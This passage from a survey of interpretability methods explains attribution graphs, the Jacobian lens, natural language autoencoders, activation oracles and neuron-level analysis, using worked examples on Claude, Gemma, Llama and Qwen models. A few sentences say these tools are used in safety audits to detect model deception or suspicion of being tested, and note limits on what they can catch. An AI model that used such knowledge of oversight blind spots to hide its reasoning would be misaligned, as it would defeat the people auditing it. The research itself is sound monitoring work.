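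Another approach calculates connections that hold for every prompt, by taking the dot product of one latent's decoder vectors with another's encoder vector. But millions of latents share the residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together still have large weights, which is another form of interference. Weighting each connection by how often both latents are active removes much of this interference, but it also hides inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

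### Why a head attends where it does

Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to the token that information came from. For example, when a prompt describes visits to an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model produced that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model identified B as correct.

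Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Before a head turns its scores into weights, its score for a pair of tokens is qᵀWk, where q and k are the residual stream at the current and the earlier token and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs write q as a sum of latents with strengths aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and k as a sum with strengths bⱼ and directions vⱼ, then

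score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

where the sum covers every pair of latents. Each pair raises or lowers attention by a definite amount. If a latent of strength 2 at the current token meets one of strength 3 at the earlier token, and uᵀWv is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 200 latents active at each token, there are 40,000 such pairs to rank.

The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. Between distant layers, information can pass through many combinations of heads. With ten heads per layer, plus the option of bypassing them all, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next. But this loses the main advantage of transcoders, because effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only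 in a small neighbourhood of the prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latent from what these heads read on "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on about 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

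For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to latents marking a correct answer, and the researchers confirmed this by moving these latents to wrong options. They could not fully explain how the model computed which answer was correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from earlier tokens.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question matched the banana's, and others did so if it did not. The model did not appear to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the question. Replacing "yellow" latents with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

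Explaining an attention score does not fully explain where a head attends, because tokens compete for the head's attention. An explanation of one example also may not generalize to others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The latent pairs in individual examples suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but testing each year showed that it attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also connected the parts of long words and linked line breaks.

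Luger and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to split an attention layer into simple units the way transcoders split an MLP. Existing replacements for attention layers use latents that each write in a single direction. They therefore split a behaviour that needs several output directions, such as copying the word that followed the current word last time, across many latents, much as a dictionary splits the ring of weekdays.

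Other groups look for the relevant directions without a dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model write and attention heads read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the query-key space into small subspaces that people can interpret, with no extra training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains the model to use sparser attention. In one of its graphs, for a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five pairs of attended tokens and heads carried 80% of the direct influence of the "large" latents on the answer "small". Many graphs still don't show why heads attend where they do. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts attribution graphs to an image generator, treats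 attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future work.

### Open tools and automated reading

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library that generates them for popular open models, along with an interface for exploring them on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs, and Luger and colleagues released the interface of their attention tool. Some researchers can also use the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 instead of training their own.

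Reading the graphs remains slow, and several groups are trying to automate it. Birardi and Paulo (2025) propose one approach in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and *ADAG* (2026) proposes another. People usually label a latent by looking at the text where it is active and the words it promotes at that same token. This can miss the latent's main effect if it comes many tokens later. *ADAG* therefore builds a profile of each latent by measuring how much each earlier token contributes to its activation and how much the latent contributes to the score of each output token, including later ones.

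Automated labels still need checking, because even careful readers make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues thought from example texts alone that a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a concept such as a harmful request can't be checked this way.

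## Translating activations into words

Other methods translate activations into words directly, without a labelled dictionary. Some list single words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Others take more compute and use a second language model to describe the activation in sentences.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the vector that leaves the last layer. The logit lens applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

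logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Near the end of the model, this is a good approximation of the actual prediction because the remaining layers add little.

The logit lens fails in early layers because later layers also change how the model represents information. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the unembedding's vector is (1, 0) for "been" and (0, 1) for "spider". An early layer represents a spider as (1, 0). Later layers then add (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1), and the model outputs "spider". The logit lens decodes the early activation as "been", even though it already represents a spider.

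*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows something similar in Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens produced words such as "been" and "not" in the middle layers, and "spider" only after layer 26.

One response is the tuned lens, which trains a linear correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. But this training doesn't reward showing intermediate steps. If an activation contains enough information to guess "eight", the tuned lens best matches the final prediction by outputting "eight" and omitting the intermediate step, "spider".

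### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the correction from the model's own computation. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′ then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier activation changes. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the effect on every word's score.

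A Jacobian computed on one prompt also reflects what that prompt happens to do with the activation. To find the words that an activation promotes in general, the researchers average over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, correctly outputs "spider". Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, given by the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly if the activation makes the model likely to produce it at some point, even if it would be an odd next word.

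Averaging over contexts can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context, while it raises the score of "Monday" by 3 in half of them and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The average effects are 1 and 0, so the lens shows "spider", as intended, but misses "Monday", even though the effect on "Monday" is larger in every context.

The J-lens is much smaller than a dictionary. For activations of width 4,096, J_ℓ has about 17 million entries, one thirty-second of the number of weights in an SAE with 65,536 latents. Reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication, and nobody has to label the directions because they already correspond to words.

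On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed it at all. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, recognisable concepts in the middle, and the next word in the last few. For example, when the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the middle layers showed "nine" and later layers showed "seven", although the model wrote neither.

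### Swapping soccer for rugby

To check that these readouts reflect something the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked highly in the J-lens. When the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby parts of the activations, the model answered "Rugby".

The exchange has to allow for the overlap between the two J-lens vectors. The researchers put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

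c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It finds the amounts of the two vectors that together best account for h. Suppose the soccer vector is (1, 0, 0), the rugby vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (2.3, 0.4, 5). Then h contains 2 units of soccer and 0.5 units of rugby, since

2(1, 0, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 0.4, 0)

Swapping the amounts gives (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third number stays the same because neither vector involves it. The dot product with the soccer vector falls from 2.3 to 1.7, and the one with the rugby vector rises from 1.7 to 2.3.

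The researchers repeated this for fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, using only replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the swap moved the replacement into the model's top five. This is less surprising given that they chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words.

A second experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that adding a J-lens vector just makes the model say the corresponding word regardless of context. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model mentioned lightning only when its reply reached the point of naming the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials.

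### The J-space and the rest of a concept

A vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can combine to produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. It contains every activation that is a sum of at most k J-lens vectors, each with a strength of zero or more, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is the activation minus that sum.

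The limit was chosen by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction until another one improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Together, these explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what an activation contains lies outside the J-space.

This small part has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers recorded the activation before the model's answer to "Tell me about" each concept, subtracted an average over 100 other concepts, and split the result in two. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the naming experiment with each part:

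| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

They scaled all the changes to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling strengthened it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% therefore shows that the J-space part has a large effect for its length, but not how much it contributes at its natural strength.

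The evidence about the remainder is stronger. Its 5% success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, so it had worked only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A few attention heads copy these vectors between positions. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model reported planted thoughts from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

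### Reasoning that never reaches the output

The J-lens is built from effects on words, so some of its link to the model's reports follows from how it is built. A more informative test is whether the same vectors represent steps that the model uses but never outputs.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also changed a rhyme the model had planned. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

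Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked best about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that later layers were computing with the new animal, and that the swap didn't simply insert the new answer, as it might if the "spider" vector contained some "eight".

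The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied that step. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. Swapping this part changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. This second rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed.

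If many parts of the model read the same vector, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap, so the model may have been using representations that the lens does not capture.

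Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

In other tasks, the relevant word does not appear in the J-lens at all. For example, no numbers appear when the model counts characters to place line breaks, though they do when someone asks how long the line is. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the model's answer to that question from 46 to 65, but did not affect where it broke lines.

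In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not just its output. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it hardly fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

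An investigator who reads the J-space can therefore expect to see only some of a model's silent reasoning. In Anthropic's safety audits, this included signs of deception, but a harmful habit that training has made automatic might not appear in the J-space.

### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise they belong together. A concept with no short name may be spread over many words or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have methods for deriving vectors for longer phrases, but expect these methods can be improved.

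A list also omits how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs or that there are eight spiders. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who cannot tell whether they are noise or content they don't recognise. It is also unclear whether the first third of the layers contains nothing that the model could put into words, or is too far from the output for an average linear map to read.

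### Is it a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing happens unconsciously in specialised systems, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works in a similar way, but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

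In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but raise several objections to the comparison. Their exchanges with the Anthropic team led to new experiments, which answer some of these objections.

Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that entry into the brain's workspace is all-or-nothing. A stimulus on the edge of perception either triggers widespread activity or fades away. Anthropic's researchers tested for the same effect in a language model by following phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings. As they changed the mixture, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, it switched sharply between the two.

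They also thought that 25 simultaneous concepts was too many, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. In later tests, the model read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole category appeared, including words the model had not yet read. Many of the 25 vectors may therefore describe different aspects of one idea.

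Another difference is that workspace neurons in the brain are thought to form a distinct population with long connections, while J-lens vectors share their dimensions with everything else in the residual stream. Activity in the brain's workspace also sustains itself through loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token and comes closest to a loop when it reads its own output. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, so it probably lacks a continuous sense of self.

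None of this affects the use of the J-lens as a tool, because a swap's effect on the answer doesn't depend on what the space is called.

### Trying it on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can check at least some of these results. Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of open models. The one that *J-Space* used for Gemma-3-4b needed only 616 Wikipedia passages, and around 100 are reportedly enough for a usable lens.

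The Gemma example reproduces the readout for one prompt but does not repeat the swaps. It therefore supports the claim that the J-lens finds intermediate steps earlier than the logit lens, but not the claim that Gemma uses those steps. Gemma-3-4b is also far smaller than the Claude models, and swaps worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on the larger ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can express relations and concepts that have no single-token name. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models to describe activations in sentences. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Chalnev independently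 developed a similar method at about the same time.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

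If h is the original activation, z the description and AR the reconstructor, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

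The loss doesn't require z to be readable, so the two models could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments, some descriptions did become garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance.

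After the warm start, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, because its output is a vector that varies smoothly with its weights. The verbaliser outputs discrete words, which gradients cannot pass back through, so it learns by reinforcement learning. The researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and reward those that lead to better reconstructions. If three descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

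The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

Better reconstruction was also associated with more informative descriptions on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small. For example, training after the warm start raised the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

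### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the "grab it" line from Lindsey and colleagues' earlier study of rhyme planning, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, became a steering vector:

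h_new = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Taking the difference cancels any reconstruction error that both versions share.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not work on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus 4.6.

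Adding a vector made from a text about mice might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had planned anything. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no numbers to promote. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

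### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. The description for the rabbit poem quoted an introduction, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

A description can contain such mistakes and still have a low loss, because the loss scores the whole description by the vector it produces. Suppose an activation is (1, 0), where the first number stands for Korean history and the second for a particular chronicle. The reconstructor turns the true sentence "the text is about Korean history" into (0.7, 0), and the false sentence "the text quotes the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" into (1, 0.2). The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so training favors the false sentence. A false sentence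 that the reconstructor ignores doesn't raise the loss either, and 20–40% of the variance remains unexplained in any case.

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation does not contain. A probe or an SAE is much less able to do this because it only applies simple operations to the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

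The researchers tried two ways to tell true claims from false ones. First, they deleted a claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Second, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim came up. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers look for recurring themes and check specific hypotheses by other means.

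All of these checks test claims about the input text. Investigators care most about claims about what the model plans or suspects, but there is no text to check those against. The rabbit and reward edits are indirect evidence that some of these claims are right. Anthropic has also used NLAs in its safety audits, partly to find signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. The trained NLA then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. A J-lens can read the same conversation at every layer with a small fraction of the compute, so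 an investigator could use it to choose which activations to describe.

### Decoders trained on known answers

A third kind of decoder, unlike the J-lens or an NLA, lets a researcher ask a specific question about an activation. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues train a language model to answer such questions, using cases where they already know the answer. For example, a user tells an assistant to build a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response, and then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The researchers give the decoder an activation from this conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. Since the instruction determines the response, the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

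Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders *activation oracles*. They found that the decoders answer questions better if they first train on a general task, such as reconstructing the text around an activation. This task needs no labels, but the question-answering stage does. Researchers can write labels only for properties they know how to set up, so for anything else, such as an unexpected motive, they have to hope the decoder generalises. An NLA can train on any activation because the activation itself is the answer.

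An oracle can also produce a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when someone asks whether a model believes that its user is Russian. An NLA description that mentions Russian without being asked about it is better evidence, although it may still be a confabulation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw both problems when they trained oracles. Rewording a question changed test scores by up to 10 points in either direction. In one case, the oracle confidently explained the model's answer as an attempt to find a memorable brand name, when the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so a more carefully trained oracle would probably do better.

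Oracles that began as NLA verbalisers did better than ones that began as plain copies of Opus 4.6. But a much simpler preparation, in which the model learns to repeat the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, often worked about as well and used less compute. With millions of training examples, this preparation sometimes led the oracle to ignore the question and recite the preceding text.

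## Reading the model's own neurons

Researchers have to train an SAE, a transcoder or an NLA before using it, and the result only approximates the model. MLP neurons are part of the model itself, so they need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Several studies published in 2026 suggest that most researchers gave up too early on studying neurons one at a time.

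### How a gated neuron works

The simple neuron described in the first section has one input vector. In most current open models, including Llama and Qwen, each neuron has two, a gate vector g and a second vector u. The neuron takes the dot product of each with its input x, passes the first through a non-linear function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

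It then adds activation × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector. The activation varies by token, but w is fixed after training.

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers between −0.28 and 0. If g·x is 2, SiLU gives 1.76. The activation is then 5.28 if u·x is 3, and −5.28 if u·x is −3, in which case the neuron subtracts w instead of adding it. But if g·x is −5, the gate is called closed, because SiLU gives only −0.03 and the activation is about 0.1 in size whether u·x is 3 or −3.

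A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two opposite ways, called its poles. The two poles may respond to different things, so some researchers describe them separately.

### Why researchers set neurons aside

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three reasons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling even one fact also seems to involve many neurons.

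Two audits from 2023 made the first reason look decisive. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's audit of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

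The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features and the features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. Reading the neurons one at a time would still be misleading, because neither feature lines up with a single neuron. Counting features and dimensions therefore can't show whether neurons are worth reading, since that depends on how real models use them.

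### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank units by their influence on the choice of verb, and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuit.

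To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They called this share *faithfulness*. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Suppose the right verb's logit normally exceeds the wrong one's by 4, and the difference is 0 when every unit is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, 5% of the preference remains without it. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

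Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had mostly used the MLP's output vector as the neuron baseline, but that vector's entries follow the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests. The researchers counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so 200 is less than 0.01% of the total for a five-token sentence.

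The SAEs in this comparison came from an open suite called Llama Scope and had eight times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. The researchers let the SAE circuits include the reconstruction error as a unit, so imperfect reconstruction alone does not explain the SAEs' worse performance. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

A small circuit may still be hard to read, and verb agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude using a cross-layer transcoder, but Arora and colleagues did not need a transcoder.

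### One job per neuron

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In his October 2026 essay, he went much further and argued that researchers can already understand most neurons in modern models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

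The blogger thezvi notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points. Since the model was the same, better tools and a different standard must explain the whole increase from 1.7% to 70%, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

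The standard matters a great deal. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as a clear case of polysemanticity. Cammarata now believes that it detects V-shaped outlines. This explanation correctly predicts that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

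Other neurons that Cammarata counts as having one job are harder to predict. He describes one that first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" as well, and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this pattern *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Each step makes sense in retrospect, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not guess the last one. A description would have to list the later strings too to be useful for prediction, even if they have a common origin.

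Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks several of the essay's examples look polysemantic and considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

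Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on the technology of the period. He argues that the exact figure matters less than why a neuron groups things together. Researchers can start with the neurons if neurons group related things, but they would have to untangle the concepts before studying anything else if models packed unrelated ones together arbitrarily.

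Cammarata's strongest evidence on this point comes from training image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% were. He also varied the model's size by a factor of 300. Smaller models had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. This contradicts what one would expect of image models under the superposition hypothesis. However, "easy to interpret" is again a judgment, and a language model has far more rare facts to store.

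### What weak activations carry

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, replaced some of these judgments with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

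The remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. If the same share mattered in Llama-3.1-8B, about 36,000 neuron activations would remain for every token. That is about 150 times the average number of active latents in the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the transcoder only approximates the model's MLPs. Circuits of 200 neurons are possible because each explains only one narrow behaviour.

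The average loss can also hide serious damage. Suppose the loss was 2.0 before the ablation, so that it rose by 0.058. If the damage is spread evenly, the correct token becomes about 6% less likely. But if it is concentrated on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and the correct token becomes about 330 times less likely. Someone looking for rare behaviour would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

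To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation in different contexts and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into *modes*. Two very different texts can belong to one mode if the neuron has the same function in both, which avoids some arguments about whether the texts are about the same thing. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, mainly represents Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also tested random directions as a baseline. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

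They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- *Detection.* A model that received only the description judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- *Simulation.* A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron undid 73% of the restorable damage.
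- *Synthesis.* A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

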